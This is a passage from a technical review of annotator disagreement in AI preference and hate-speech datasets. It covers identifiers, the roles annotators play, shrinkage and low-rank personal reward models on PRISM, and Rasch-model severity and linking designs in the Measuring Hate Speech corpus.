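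Annotators can also pass every self-consistency check while answering different questions, for example if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend detecting this with interviews, or with statistical tests of whether an item works differently for different groups. The distinction matters because a misunderstood question can be fixed by rewording it, whereas a real difference in values may call for different models.

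### What disappears with the identifiers

Work on emotion labels shows how many different processes can leave the same vote shares behind. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, give an example with three annotators who can each assign several emotions to a sentence:

| Situation | First annotator | Second annotator | Third annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
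| One person sees both emotions | Fear and anticipation | Fear | No emotion |
| Two readings compete | Fear | Fear | Anticipation |
| One person skips the sentence | Fear and anticipation | Fear | Blank |

If the analyst treats the blank as "no emotion", every row has two thirds of the annotators choosing fear and one third choosing anticipation, so a majority vote gives fear each time. Only the second row contains an annotator who saw anticipation instead of fear, a difference that is visible in the separate records but not in the totals.

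Other patterns are visible only if identifiers link a person's labels across items. GoEmotions, a dataset with 82 annotators, has these identifiers, so Öhman and colleagues could compare each annotator with others who labeled the same texts. Annotators ranged from applying 0.24 fewer labels per text than the others to applying 1.94 more. Some also tended to combine particular pairs of emotions, such as anger and annoyance, more often than expected from their general habits. This analysis is impossible for BRIGHTER, another emotion dataset, which has between five and 30 ratings per text but no persistent identifiers.

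Missing answers can also make someone look like a dissenter. Three people labeled the 1,677 sentences of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, but one assigned an emotion to only 184. On a scale from 0 to 1, this person's agreement with the first annotator was 0.08 over the whole book and 0.39 on those 184 sentences. A filter based on agreement might have removed this annotator for unusual opinions when they had mostly left the fields blank. The rise may overstate their agreement, though, because the other two annotators also agreed more on those sentences, which suggests the sentences were easier.

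### Three roles for annotators

Whether a dissenting judgment is worth keeping depends on why the developer asked for it. Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators can have: they can extend the designers' judgment, provide evidence, or hold authority. Evidence can concern either facts or the views of a community, and the difference matters for minorities:

| Role | Meaning of a dissenting judgment | Is it a loss if it disappears? |
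|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | Someone misjudged what the designers want | No |
| Evidence about facts | Usually a mistake, sometimes knowledge that others lack | Only if the dissenter knows something the others don't |
| Evidence about a community's views | Part of the community sees the matter differently | Yes |
| Authority | A vote by a representative of the public | Yes, if it is never cast or never counted |

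When annotators act as an extension of the designers, they apply the designers' preferences to more cases than the designers have time to judge. OpenAI described its InstructGPT annotators this way, and its test of their agreement with researchers fits that purpose. Designers who overrule a dissenter then lose nothing they wanted, unless they want to follow the public's views.

When annotators provide evidence about facts, such as a safe dose of medicine, the Dawid–Skene model is close to its original use. Weighting annotators by accuracy is then appropriate, and most of the dissent lost is error. Exceptions arise when experience gives some people better access to the facts. For instance, members of a group that a response might harm may recognise the danger when others don't. Coyne therefore recommends a diverse panel for such questions, even if it isn't proportional to the population.

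Questions about a community's views, such as whether it finds an expression offensive, call for the opposite treatment, because the developer wants to measure the distribution of opinion. Replacing a 90 to 10 split with a unanimous label makes the measurement wrong, and removing people who disagree makes it worse. For these questions, Coyne advises keeping the percentages rather than using agreement scores or majority labels.

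Under the authority model, annotators resemble a small legislature. Their judgments bind the developer because the annotators represent the public, whether or not the judgments are correct. Coyne thinks this model suits contested political questions, but only if the annotators are a random or representative group and the developer agrees to be bound. Few preference datasets come close to meeting these conditions.

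People commonly accept majority rule as a fair way to settle disputes, so under this model being outvoted is not necessarily a wrong. But a subgroup has a complaint if 72.9% of three-person panels include none of its members, or if a filter removes its members before the votes are counted. Majority rule is also easier to justify when everyone wins sometimes, so someone who loses on every question about a particular value has less reason to accept the result.

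Coyne calls the failure to consider a minority's preferences, when there is an ethical reason to, "majoritarian collapse". It can arise when developers want to learn what a community thinks, or to give it a say, but use tools designed for extension, such as removing outliers. Vague instructions add to the confusion. OpenAI told annotators to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which left them to guess whether to apply company policy, their own judgment or their community's standards.

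Coyne proposes collecting judgments about different qualities separately and treating each according to its purpose. In the example with 80 comparisons, the dissenter would then have full weight on the 50 that concern quality and count as one voice in ten on the 30 that concern values. Somebody would still have to decide which comparisons belong in which set and how much each set should influence the model. Coyne notes that the second decision again requires choosing among the designers' own preferences, evidence and a vote.

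## PRISM: many judgments per person, none on a shared comparison

PRISM has identifiers that link each person's judgments, which HH-RLHF lacks, but no two people judged the same comparison. An analyst can follow one person across judgments but can't directly check how anyone else would have judged the same responses.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models. Participants first completed a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from a language model. The researchers then asked each participant to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about a topic people around them disagree on.

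Participants wrote their own prompts. Up to four models answered the first one, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't display the number. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two responses per turn.

This produced 8,011 conversations, 27,172 comparisons and 68,371 scored responses. About 70% of the comparisons come from later turns, where both responses are from the same model and their scores tend to be closer. According to Zhang and colleagues, the median participant judged 19 comparisons, and each prompt had one annotator. In the annotation table's notation, N is 27,172, K is 1, J is 1,500 and M is about 18. HH-RLHF also has a K of 1, but its M is about 80 times as large.

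Each rating has a participant code and is linked to a profile with traits such as age, gender, religion and country. Kirk and colleagues used the profiles to test how the choice of annotators affects other people. They drew panels from the US participants, selected the model that each panel rated highest on average, and checked how others rated that model. Smaller panels were more likely to select a worse model. For the US sample as a whole, panels of 100 white participants did at least as well as representative panels of the same size, but they left non-white participants worse off, a loss hidden by the overall average.

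### Two judgments by the same person

Linked judgments can distinguish the uniform world, where everyone chooses response 1 with probability 0.74, from the divided world, where 80% of people choose it with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.1. Suppose each person judges the pair twice, and the two answers are independent given that person's preference:

| Answers by one person | Uniform world | Divided world |
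|---|---|---|
| Response 1 both times | 0.5476 | 0.65 |
| One of each | 0.3848 | 0.18 |
| Response 2 both times | 0.0676 | 0.17 |

Response 1 still gets 74% of the answers in both worlds, but people in the divided world repeat themselves more often. The difference in the first row, 0.1024, is the variance between people in their probability of choosing response 1:

$$0.8 \times (0.9-0.74)^2 + 0.2 \times (0.1-0.74)^2 = 0.1024.$$

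A few hundred pairs of answers are enough to distinguish the worlds, provided the analyst knows that both answers in each pair came from the same person.

Shirali and colleagues use this difference to correct the training loss. Let $q_{11}$ be the probability that a person chooses response 1 both times, and $q_{12}$ the probability that they choose response 1 and then response 2. The two add up to the overall share for response 1. Their Lemma 5.3 estimates the variance of people's leads, V, as

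$$V = \frac{q_{11} - (q_{11}+q_{12})^2}{\sigma'(d)^2},$$

where d is the average lead of response 1 and σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve. The numerator is the variance in choice probabilities, which is 0.1024 in the divided world. Dividing by the squared slope converts it into points of reward.

The usual loss assumes that the share choosing response 1 is σ(d). When people's leads vary, the actual share is usually closer to 50%. The corrected loss instead uses

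$$P(\text{response 1}) \approx \sigma(d) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\sigma''(d)\,V.$$

Here σ″ is the curvature, which is negative when d is positive, and α sets the strength of the correction. Setting α to 0 gives the usual loss, and the theoretically recommended value is 1.

Suppose half of a population rates response 1 two points above response 2 and the other half is indifferent. The average lead is one point, and 69% choose response 1. A pooled reward model would estimate the lead at 0.80. Linked judgments give an estimated variance in the lead of 0.94, close to the true value of 1, and the corrected loss then gives an estimated average lead of 1.01.

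The approximation is much worse when people are deeply divided. In the divided world, the actual share for response 1 is 74%. The corrected formula predicts 64%, even with the true average lead and variance, while the uncorrected formula predicts 79%, which is closer.

Shirali and colleagues tested the correction in their simulation with 40 responses on a circle. Ordinary DPO had favored the central response. With α set to 1, the trained model favored the responses ten steps to either side of it, which have the highest average reward. Larger values of α strengthened this preference. They didn't test the correction on a real language model.

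Applying it to PRISM would involve another approximation, because Lemma 5.3 requires the probability that someone gives the same answer twice to the same comparison, and participants rarely judged a comparison twice. Shirali and colleagues propose training a separate model on pairs of different comparisons by the same person to predict how often that person chooses the first response in both. The analyst then gives this model the same comparison as both members of the pair. A participant with 19 comparisons supplies 171 pairs, so training data are plentiful, but the estimate for a repeated comparison is an extrapolation.

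### Separating people from prompts

Because participants wrote their own prompts, an unusual record may come from an unusual person or from unusual questions. If one participant's average score is 40 and another's is 70, the first may be harder to please, or may have asked questions that the models answered badly. The predicted scores would be the same if an analyst assumed that the first participant was ten points more generous and that every response they saw was ten points worse. An analyst couldn't separate these explanations with more conversations of this kind, but could with other people's scores on the same responses.

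Comparing one person's scores for two responses cancels out how generously that person scores, since generosity affects both scores equally. Differences in taste are still hard to isolate, because someone who picks the longer response 80% of the time may like long responses or may ask questions that need long answers.

Kirk and colleagues found that the topics in PRISM vary with participants' traits. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older people talked more about elections and travel. The topic also affected which models did well. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, ranked high in conversations about controversial topics but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. If two age groups prefer different models, the difference could therefore come partly from the topics they discussed.

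Comparing people who happened to ask nearly the same thing partly solves this problem. When the researchers grouped similar prompts, 84% of the groups were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would make them. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed among people who asked the same question, which suggests that topics don't explain all the differences in PRISM. But these participants usually saw responses from different models, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

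Further analysis requires a model that makes responses to different prompts comparable, such as a reward model, which scores their text. If the model misses a feature that is more common in some people's conversations than in others', an analyst may mistake the effect of that feature for a personal preference. In a regression by Kirk and colleagues, known features such as length, formatting and refusals explained only 6% of the variation in participants' scores.

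### Estimating individuals by shrinkage

Even with a suitable model, 19 comparisons say little about one person. An estimate from that person's judgments alone is noisy, while the population average ignores how the person differs from others. Shrinkage combines the two:

$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{own average} + (1-w) \times \text{population average}, \qquad w = \frac{v}{v + s/n}.$$

Here v is the variance between people, s is the noise variance of a single judgment, and n is the number of judgments from that person. More judgments make the person's own average more reliable, which increases its weight.

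If v is 1 and s is 6, the weight is 0.5 after six judgments and 0.8 after 24. If someone's true value is 2 points above the population average, their estimate will be about 1 point above it after six judgments, half the true difference, and about 1.6 points above it after 24.

Statisticians accept this distortion because shrinkage reduces the average error. After six judgments, the mean squared error is 1 with either the person's own average or the population average alone, and 0.5 with shrinkage.

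Shrinkage does not help everyone, though. For someone whose true value is a distance d from the population average, the expected squared error with shrinkage is 0.25 + 0.25d². This exceeds 1, the expected error of their own unadjusted record, when d is more than about 1.73. If people's values follow a normal distribution, about one person in twelve is this far from the average.

Shrinkage can also make a subgroup look closer to the population average than it is. Suppose every member's true value is 1 point above the population average and each has made six judgments. The average of their shrunken estimates will be only about 0.5 points above it, however many members there are. An analyst studying the subgroup should instead average its members' original judgments, or shrink each member toward the subgroup's average. Both methods require a record of who belongs to the subgroup.

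### How people use the rating scale

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied shrinkage to the scores in PRISM. The name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, where "empirical" means that the data determine how much to shrink. Raj trained one reward model on comparisons from all participants and then fitted a line for each of 1,394 people:

$$\text{score} = a_j \times \text{reward} + b_j + \text{noise}.$$

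The offset $b_j$ describes how generously person j rates in general. The slope $a_j$ is the number of points by which their score rises when the reward model's score rises by one. PEBS shrinks both toward the population's values. The table gives the typical error when predicting scores that Raj had held back:

| Method | Error, in points on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
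| A separate line for each person | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Shrinkage reduced the error by 8.58% compared with a single line. The reduction was 5.88% when Raj held back whole conversations, so some of the original gain probably came from using other scores from the same conversation.

The estimated offsets vary between people with a standard deviation of about 11 points, while single scores have a noise of 23.5 points. The formula above gives a person's own offset a weight of 0.56 after six scores and 0.91 after 50, roughly the average number of scores per participant.

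The model's accuracy at predicting people's choices stayed at 68.34% with PEBS. Adding a constant to all of someone's predicted scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change which response scores highest. Only one participant had a negative slope, and it was close to zero.

Most of the gain therefore reflects how people use the scale. Shrinking only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, and this kind of gain persisted when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they contained no information about the responses. PEBS is no better than a pooled model at predicting which response a person will prefer.

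Raj also checked whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or English fluency explained the personal slopes and offsets. Only gender's effect remained significant after correcting for the number of tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in offsets. A collector who recorded these six traits but no identifiers would miss almost all of these individual differences. Traits could still be more useful for predicting preferences, since people from two countries could be equally generous with their scores and still like different responses.

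With about three scores per person, PEBS did worse than a single line for everyone. With five scores it did better, whereas separate lines without shrinkage needed 20 to match the single line. Over the whole dataset, predictions improved for 71.9% of participants and got worse for 28.1%. Raj warns that if people from underrepresented groups contribute fewer ratings, the method moves their estimates furthest toward the average, and recommends a separate check on minority annotators.

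### Personal reward models from shared parts

To predict choices better than a pooled model, a personal reward model must be able to rank the same responses differently for different people. Training one from scratch on a few judgments isn't feasible. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, instead build every personal model from the same small set of scores:

$$r_j(y) = w_{j1}R_1(y) + w_{j2}R_2(y) + \dots + w_{jB}R_B(y).$$

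Each $R_k$ scores response y on one shared dimension, and the weights $w_{jk}$ describe how much person j cares about each dimension. One dimension might reward brevity and another warmth, but the dimensions are learned in training and may not match any named quality. Statisticians call such a model low-rank because a few dimensions generate the rewards of everyone in the table.

Training estimates the shared scores and the weights together, using identifiers to link each person's choices. It averages the loss within each person first, so someone who judges many comparisons doesn't count more than someone who judges few. For a new person, the developer keeps the shared scores fixed and estimates only that person's weights. This takes much less data than fitting a separate linear model for each person. Bose and colleagues represent each response by 4,096 numbers, so each separate model would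 have 4,096 weights to estimate.

They tested the method on 1,286 PRISM participants, using half to learn the shared scores and treating the other half as new. The method used an average of just under four comparisons per person for training or for fitting the weights. The table shows how often each method predicted the preferred response in other comparisons by the same people. VPL and PAL are earlier methods for learning personal reward models.

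| Reward model | People in the training data | New people |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| VPL | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 70.8% | 59.0% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 71.0% |

A ten-point gain for new people is large, given that four choices between two responses have only 16 possible outcomes and can sort people only roughly. Part of the gain may come from what people ask about. Each participant wrote the prompts for both their training and test comparisons, so weights that suit their usual topics would also improve the predictions.

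The gain was smaller on a set of Reddit summaries, where annotators didn't write the posts. LoRe predicted the choices of new annotators 2.4 to 6.2 percentage points more accurately than a single model, depending on the amount of training data. That test had only 40 annotators and a different task, so it doesn't show how much of the gain on PRISM came from topics.

Personal models could also help estimate the average reward. Shirali and colleagues suggest relabeling the comparisons with the models' averaged scores, after which a developer can use ordinary DPO. This works only as well as the personal models do, and models of people with unusual preferences are the hardest to get right.

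### What a small subgroup gains and loses

Shared dimensions help a subgroup with little data because everyone's judgments help estimate them. In a simple linear model, the estimation error is roughly proportional to the square root of the ratio of weights to judgments. If the shared dimensions are already known and suit the subgroup, estimating five weights instead of 100 from the same judgments reduces the error by a factor of about 4.5.

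Mukherjee and colleagues use the same structure in SharedRep-RLHF, with one set of weights per group, and compare it with the separate reward models of MaxMin-RLHF.

In one test with film reviews, both simulated groups liked concise texts, and the minority also wanted positive ones. In a test with school mathematics, both valued correct answers, but the majority preferred short solutions and the minority preferred detailed, step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how well the language model's responses matched the minority's simulated preferences:

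| Task | Minority's share of the data | Separate reward models | Shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 |
| Film reviews | 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 |
| Mathematics | 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| Mathematics | 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| Mathematics | 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 |

With the true rewards, the scores would have been 0.808 for film reviews and 0.415 for mathematics. Sharing helped most when the minority was small. In mathematics, separate models did better once the minority supplied 15% of the data, which would be expected if the shared features fit the minority's preferences imperfectly. Chance probably played a part too, since the separate models scored higher with a 1% minority (0.239) than with a 5% minority.

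Mukherjee and colleagues also derive an error bound for each group that shrinks with the size of the whole dataset instead of the group's own share. This can't hold for a group's weights in general, because if a group had made no judgments, the data wouldn't determine its weights, however many judgments other groups had made. Other groups' judgments can be used to estimate the dimensions, but a subgroup's position on them has to be estimated from its own members' judgments.

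A subgroup loses most when it cares about something outside the shared dimensions. Suppose most annotators differ over length and tone, while 2% want responses that affirm their faith. If the model has two dimensions, they will probably come to represent length and tone, because these explain far more of the choices. When two responses differ only in religious content, the model will then give each a 50% chance of being chosen, even for someone who would choose the religious one nine times out of ten. If religious responses also tend to be longer, the model may fit this person's choices as a preference for length and give high scores to long secular responses.

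Further judgments from the same person won't correct this while the shared scores stay fixed. With simple shrinkage, the weight on a person's own record approaches 1 as judgments accumulate, so the estimate eventually shows how unusual the person is. In a low-rank model, more judgments only make the person's weights on the existing dimensions more precise. To correct the estimate, the developer would have to add a dimension and retrain with enough judgments from people who care about that dimension.

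The responses must also differ on the values being studied. Zhang and colleagues found that PRISM's responses vary too little for standard training methods to learn preferences along two major dimensions of human values.

Restrictions on the weights can also exclude people. LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, so it can represent someone who dislikes what one dimension rewards only if another dimension rewards the opposite. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) allows negative weights, so one dimension can represent both people who like a quality and people who dislike it.

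Freedman proposes using personal reward models as a jury that votes on a language model's candidate responses. As society's values change, a developer would recruit new participants and fit their weights on the original dimensions. This takes little data from each person, since earlier research found that ten comparisons can be enough to fit one person's weights. But if the new participants care about something that the original dimensions don't cover, their models' votes can't reflect it.

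## The Measuring Hate Speech corpus: linking annotators who share few items

PRISM's participants never judged each other's comparisons, so an analyst can't fully separate unusual people from unusual prompts. *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) describes the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which avoids this problem. Many of its annotators have no items in common, but chains of shared items connect them all.

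*The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of 50,070 comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. The 11,143 annotators came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and rated comments one at a time. They answered ten questions about each comment they rated, such as whether it was disrespectful, dehumanised a group or supported violence. Nine questions had five possible answers, and the tenth, which asked whether the comment was hate speech, had three.

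### How the assignments connect people

Each annotator received 26 comments, about one in every 1,900 in the corpus. Twenty were ordinary comments, divided into five groups of four. Each group went to four annotators, so an annotator shared ordinary comments with at most 15 others.

The other six comments came from a reference set that the researchers chose by hand to cover the range from supportive speech to calls for genocide. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) counts 70 reference comments with more than 200 annotations each. If annotators drew six of these at random, any two annotators would have a 43% chance of sharing at least one. Most pairs who share none can still be compared through a third annotator who shares comments with both. The reference comments account for six of every 26 ratings, or 23%.

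Kennedy and colleagues also made sure that every annotator saw both mild and extreme comments. Less than 1% of online comments are hate speech, so a random batch of 20 would usually contain none. The researchers used a preliminary model to predict how hateful each comment was and included comments with different predicted levels in every batch. Otherwise, some annotators might have given low ratings only because they saw mild comments.

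### From test questions to severity

To compare annotators who rated different comments, Kennedy and colleagues used an item response model. Researchers developed these models for tests, where a score of five out of ten means more if the questions were hard. In the simplest one, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer depends on the difference between a person's ability θ and a question's difficulty b, as *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) explains:

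$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta - b).$$

Someone with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. The formula is the same as the Bradley–Terry model's, with the person and the question as the two competitors.

The many-facet Rasch model adds other influences on a score, such as the examiner and the task, according to Eckes (2009), in *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*. Let $p_k$ be the probability that annotator j gives comment n answer k on question i, where higher answers are more hateful. For the hate speech corpus, the model is

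$$\log\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k.$$

| Term | Name | Meaning of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta_n$ | Comment score | The comment is more hateful |
| $\delta_i$ | Question difficulty | Fewer comments qualify, as with the question about genocide |
| $\alpha_j$ | Severity | The annotator is less ready to choose a more hateful answer |
| $\tau_k$ | Threshold | The step from answer k − 1 to answer k is harder to reach |

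The word "severity" comes from exams, where a severe examiner gives low marks. In this corpus, a severe annotator gives low ratings for hatefulness, because they have a high bar for calling a comment hateful.

Suppose a comment has a score of 1.5, the question has a difficulty of 0.5 and the threshold is 0. For an annotator with a severity of 0, the right side is 1, so the more hateful of two adjacent answers is 2.7 times as likely as the other. For an annotator with a severity of 2, the right side is −1, and the less hateful answer is 2.7 times as likely.

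The two annotators will often disagree, and the model treats this as normal. Under the Dawid–Skene model, each disagreement would mean that at least one of them had made an error. Kennedy and colleagues want each person to apply their own standard consistently, so that a single number can describe it and the comment scores can be adjusted for it. They therefore don't measure quality by agreement between annotators.

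The model still cannot represent people who rank the comments differently. It assumes that the more hateful a comment is, the more likely every annotator is to give answers that indicate hate. If most annotators find attacks on nationality worse than attacks on religion, someone who finds the opposite will fit the model badly at any severity. Kennedy and colleagues ran the model four times, removing growing shares of annotators whose ratings they considered low in quality. If poor fit counts against an annotator, this kind of filter can remove careful annotators who disagree with the majority along with careless ones.

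### Strict people or mild comments

Severity means little unless the annotators are connected. Suppose two groups of annotators rate different comments and answer a single question, whether a comment is hateful, with yes or no. The question's difficulty and threshold are both 0. The first group answers yes 73% of the time, and the second group 50%. The second group may have seen milder comments or may have a higher bar:

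| | Milder comments | Stricter annotators |
|---|---|---|
| First group: comment scores | 1 | 1 |
| First group: severity | 0 | 0 |
| Second group: comment scores | 0 | 1 |
| Second group: severity | 0 | 1 |
| Yes answers in the first group | 73% | 73% |
| Yes answers in the second group | 50% | 50% |

The two explanations fit equally well because only the difference between comment score and severity affects the answers. Adding any constant c to all comment scores and all severities in one group changes nothing:

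$$(\theta_n + c) - (\alpha_j + c) = \theta_n - \alpha_j.$$

Every possible set of answers therefore has the same probability under both explanations. More ratings of this kind would make comparisons within each group more precise, but not comparisons between the groups. Shrinkage could give a single answer, but *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a study of leaderboards with the same problem, points out that such methods don't create the missing evidence.

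One link comment is enough to remove the ambiguity, because the formula gives it the same score for both groups. Suppose the second group also rates a comment from the first group's set, with a score of 1. If the second group's own comments were milder, 73% of its members should call the link comment hateful, but only 50% should if its members are stricter. With 100 annotators in each group, chance alone would typically make the groups' answers differ by about seven percentage points, so a gap of 23 points would be clear evidence that the second group is stricter.

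Linacre's software for fitting these models checks for such gaps. His guide, *Judging Plans and Facets*, gives an example in which one set of students does one task and another set does a different task. The analyst can compare students within a set but can't tell whether the lower-scoring set is weaker or had the harder task. Linacre suggests having some students do both tasks. If it is too late for that, the analyst can assume that the tasks are equally hard or that the two sets are equally able on average.

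Researchers can justify a similar assumption by assigning comments to annotators at random. Two groups of annotators would then see comments that are about equally hateful on average, even if the groups have no comments in common. The assumption fails if one group rates comments from Reddit and the other rates comments from YouTube. Random assignment within each period also doesn't help if everyone's standards change over time. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) shows that this shared drift looks the same as a change in the items. Having the same annotators rate some old comments again would reveal the drift, because the comments themselves haven't changed.

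An analyst can also break the connections by leaving out data. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* analysed 142,030 marks from a clinical exam for British doctors. The full data were connected, but the data from two rounds alone split into 19 separate sets. Anyone who studies only the comments about one minority, or removes many annotators, should therefore check that the remaining data are still connected.

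### How many links are enough

Most evidence on sparse designs comes from educational testing, where examiners' severity can affect people's results. *Monitoring Sources of Variability Within the Test of Spoken English Assessment System* (Myford and Wolfe, 2000) found that adjusting for severity would have moved two thirds of examinees' scores by 0.5 to 3.6 points on this test, which is run by the testing organisation ETS. Adjustment is easiest when every examiner scores everything, the equivalent of the full table in DICES-350, but this is rarely affordable. *A Simulation Study of the Effect of Rater Designs on Ability Estimation* found that this full design gave the least biased results, while nested designs, which keep groups of examiners separate, produced biased estimates of ability.

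A connected design can be very sparse. In Linacre's example, 32 students each wrote three essays, so 12 judges scoring every essay would produce 1,152 ratings. He shows that 96 ratings, one per essay, can still connect everyone if each student's three essays go to different judges, though the estimates are much less precise.

This plan uses the student as the link and assumes that all three essays measure the same ability. In the hate speech corpus, each annotator gives ten answers about a comment, but these can't link annotators because they all come from the same person. With only one annotator per comment, there would be no links between annotators.

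Long chains of links are also unreliable. In *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music*, 99 listeners rated four pieces of music each, sharing two with the previous listener and two with the next. The last listener shared two with the first, so the links formed a ring. This connects all 99 listeners, but those on opposite sides are about 50 steps apart. Each step adds error, so the standard error of the difference in their severity is about five times as large as for neighbors.

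Suppose instead that all 99 had rated the same two pieces, plus two that no one else rated. The same number of ratings would cover 200 pieces instead of 198. We could compare any two listeners as precisely as neighbors on the ring. But 198 of the pieces would have only one rating each.

DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, compared such options for exams. When only some examinees had more than one score, standard errors were smallest if all examiners scored a common link set, though still larger than when two examiners scored every examinee. DeMars and colleagues recommend a common link set when most examinees can be scored only once.

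When every examinee had two scores, the pattern of overlap mattered little. Errors were slightly larger when examiners shared one examinee with each of many colleagues than when they shared many examinees with two colleagues. This seems to conflict with the calculation for the ring, which favors spreading the links. One possible reason is that the standard error of an individual examiner's severity can be much smaller than the errors in comparisons between distant examiners.

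The choice of link items also affects how stable the links are. Myford (2000), in *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, studied a session of the Test of Spoken English in which all examiners scored six benchmark tapes in addition to their normal work. Every set of tapes she tried was enough to put all examiners and examinees on one scale, but the links were most stable with tapes of the strongest speakers and least stable with tapes of the weakest.

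Wind and Jones (2018), in *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*, simulated a sparse design and varied the size and quality of the link sets. Estimates for examinees and tasks barely changed, even with small link sets. Estimates for examiners were also fairly stable but worsened more as the link set shrank. Researchers who want to learn about annotators may therefore need more links than those who only want to score comments.

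Real examiners were less predictable. Yeates, McCray and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the influence of different linking patterns*, used an exam in which 113 medical students performed 12 clinical tasks before eight separate groups of examiners. To link the groups, 73 examiners also scored four videos each. The researchers calculated how much each student's score should change to correct for severity, then repeated this with fewer videos:

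| Videos per examiner | Median correlation with the four-video adjustments | Range across choices of videos |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.87–0.97 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.65–0.94 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.36–0.91 |

These correlations overstate the stability, because the smaller sets of videos are part of the set of four. When the researchers compared adjustments based on two videos with adjustments based on the other two, the median correlation was only 0.58. By contrast, Yeates and colleagues report that Wind and Jones found correlations of at least 0.99 between estimates from three, six and eight links. The two studies correlate different quantities, but they also differ in that Wind and Jones's simulated examiners follow the model exactly, whereas a real examiner may dislike one particular performance. With only one or two links, that dislike looks like general severity.

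The hate speech corpus gives each person six reference comments, which is few by this standard. Annotators also share 20 ordinary comments with others, which helps. But each person's severity is estimated from at most 26 comments, so the estimate is better suited to adjusting comment scores than to describing an individual in detail.

### When severity depends on the subject

Giving each annotator a single severity assumes that they apply the same standard to every comment. Suppose an annotator's severity is −0.5 for comments about their own ethnic group and 0.5 for equally many other comments. Their average severity is about 0, the same as that of someone whose severity is 0 for every comment. Testing researchers use the term differential rater functioning when a rater's standard varies with the examinee's group.

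To detect this in the hate speech corpus, an analyst needs people who rated both kinds of comments. Members of the group and other annotators must also rate the same comments about the group, or linked ones. If only members rated comments about their group, the analyst couldn't tell whether the members were especially sensitive or the comments were especially hateful.

Even with this overlap, the model can identify only annotators' relative sensitivity. If every annotator were one point more sensitive to comments about a group, the model would score those comments one point higher. The data can therefore show that members of the group have a lower threshold for hate speech than other annotators, but not which threshold is correct.

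Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, tested for such differences in three ways. They first fitted separate models to comments about Black people and comments about white people. For each of the 4,276 annotators who rated both kinds, they subtracted the annotator's severity for comments about Black people from the annotator's severity for comments about white people. A positive result, or lean, means greater sensitivity to comments about Black people.

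The median lean was 0.35 for Black annotators and −0.03 for white annotators. For a typical Black annotator, the odds of moving up to a more hateful answer were 1.42 times as high when a comment was about Black people as when it was about white people, compared with 0.97 times for a typical white annotator. Leans varied widely within both groups and also differed by political ideology, religion, gender and sexual orientation.

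Much of the variation between individuals is probably noise. The corpus has 7,333 annotations of comments about white people, so these 4,276 annotators rated an average of at most 1.7 such comments each. The median lean of a group of thousands can still be reliable, even though the individual leans are too noisy to show any one annotator's view.

The second test used a single model with an adjustment for each combination of annotator and target group. The estimated adjustments correlated with the leans at 0.77 and were in the same direction, but for most annotators they weren't significantly different from zero.

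The third test used groups instead of individuals, so the researchers could include smaller minorities. They divided both annotators and targets into eight racial categories and estimated an adjustment for each of the 64 combinations. In most categories, annotators were more sensitive to comments about their own group. The effect was significant for white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators, but not for Latinx, Native American or Pacific Islander annotators or those in the "other" category. Small samples may explain some of these null results, though not the one for Latinx annotators, who supplied many ratings.

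The reference comments have enough ratings to compare groups directly, which is a simpler check. On one comment that insulted a Black person, Black annotators gave higher ratings than white annotators for disrespect, insult, humiliation and hate speech, but the two groups agreed about violence. Standard agreement scores did not show this difference, because members of each group can agree with each other while the groups differ. The scores were about as high among Black annotators as among white annotators.

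Sachdeva and colleagues avoid calling these differences bias, because there is no established true rating. They argue that if any group's standards should change, it should be the majority's, since the majority lacks the experience of the people targeted. Subtracting a minority's extra sensitivity from the ratings would treat it as a flaw in measurement, and would remove useful information if people recognise coded insults against their own group that others overlook.

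### False alarms in sparse networks

Sparse data make differential functioning harder to detect than ordinary severity. *Detecting Rater Effects under Rating Designs with Varying Levels of Missingness* (Stafford, Wolfe and colleagues, 2018) reports a simulation in which missing ratings had almost no effect on how well the researchers identified severe examiners. In *The Effects of Incomplete Rating Designs in Combination With Rater Effects*, Wind and Jones (2019) could also detect severity and leniency with each of three incomplete designs, including one with common link performances.

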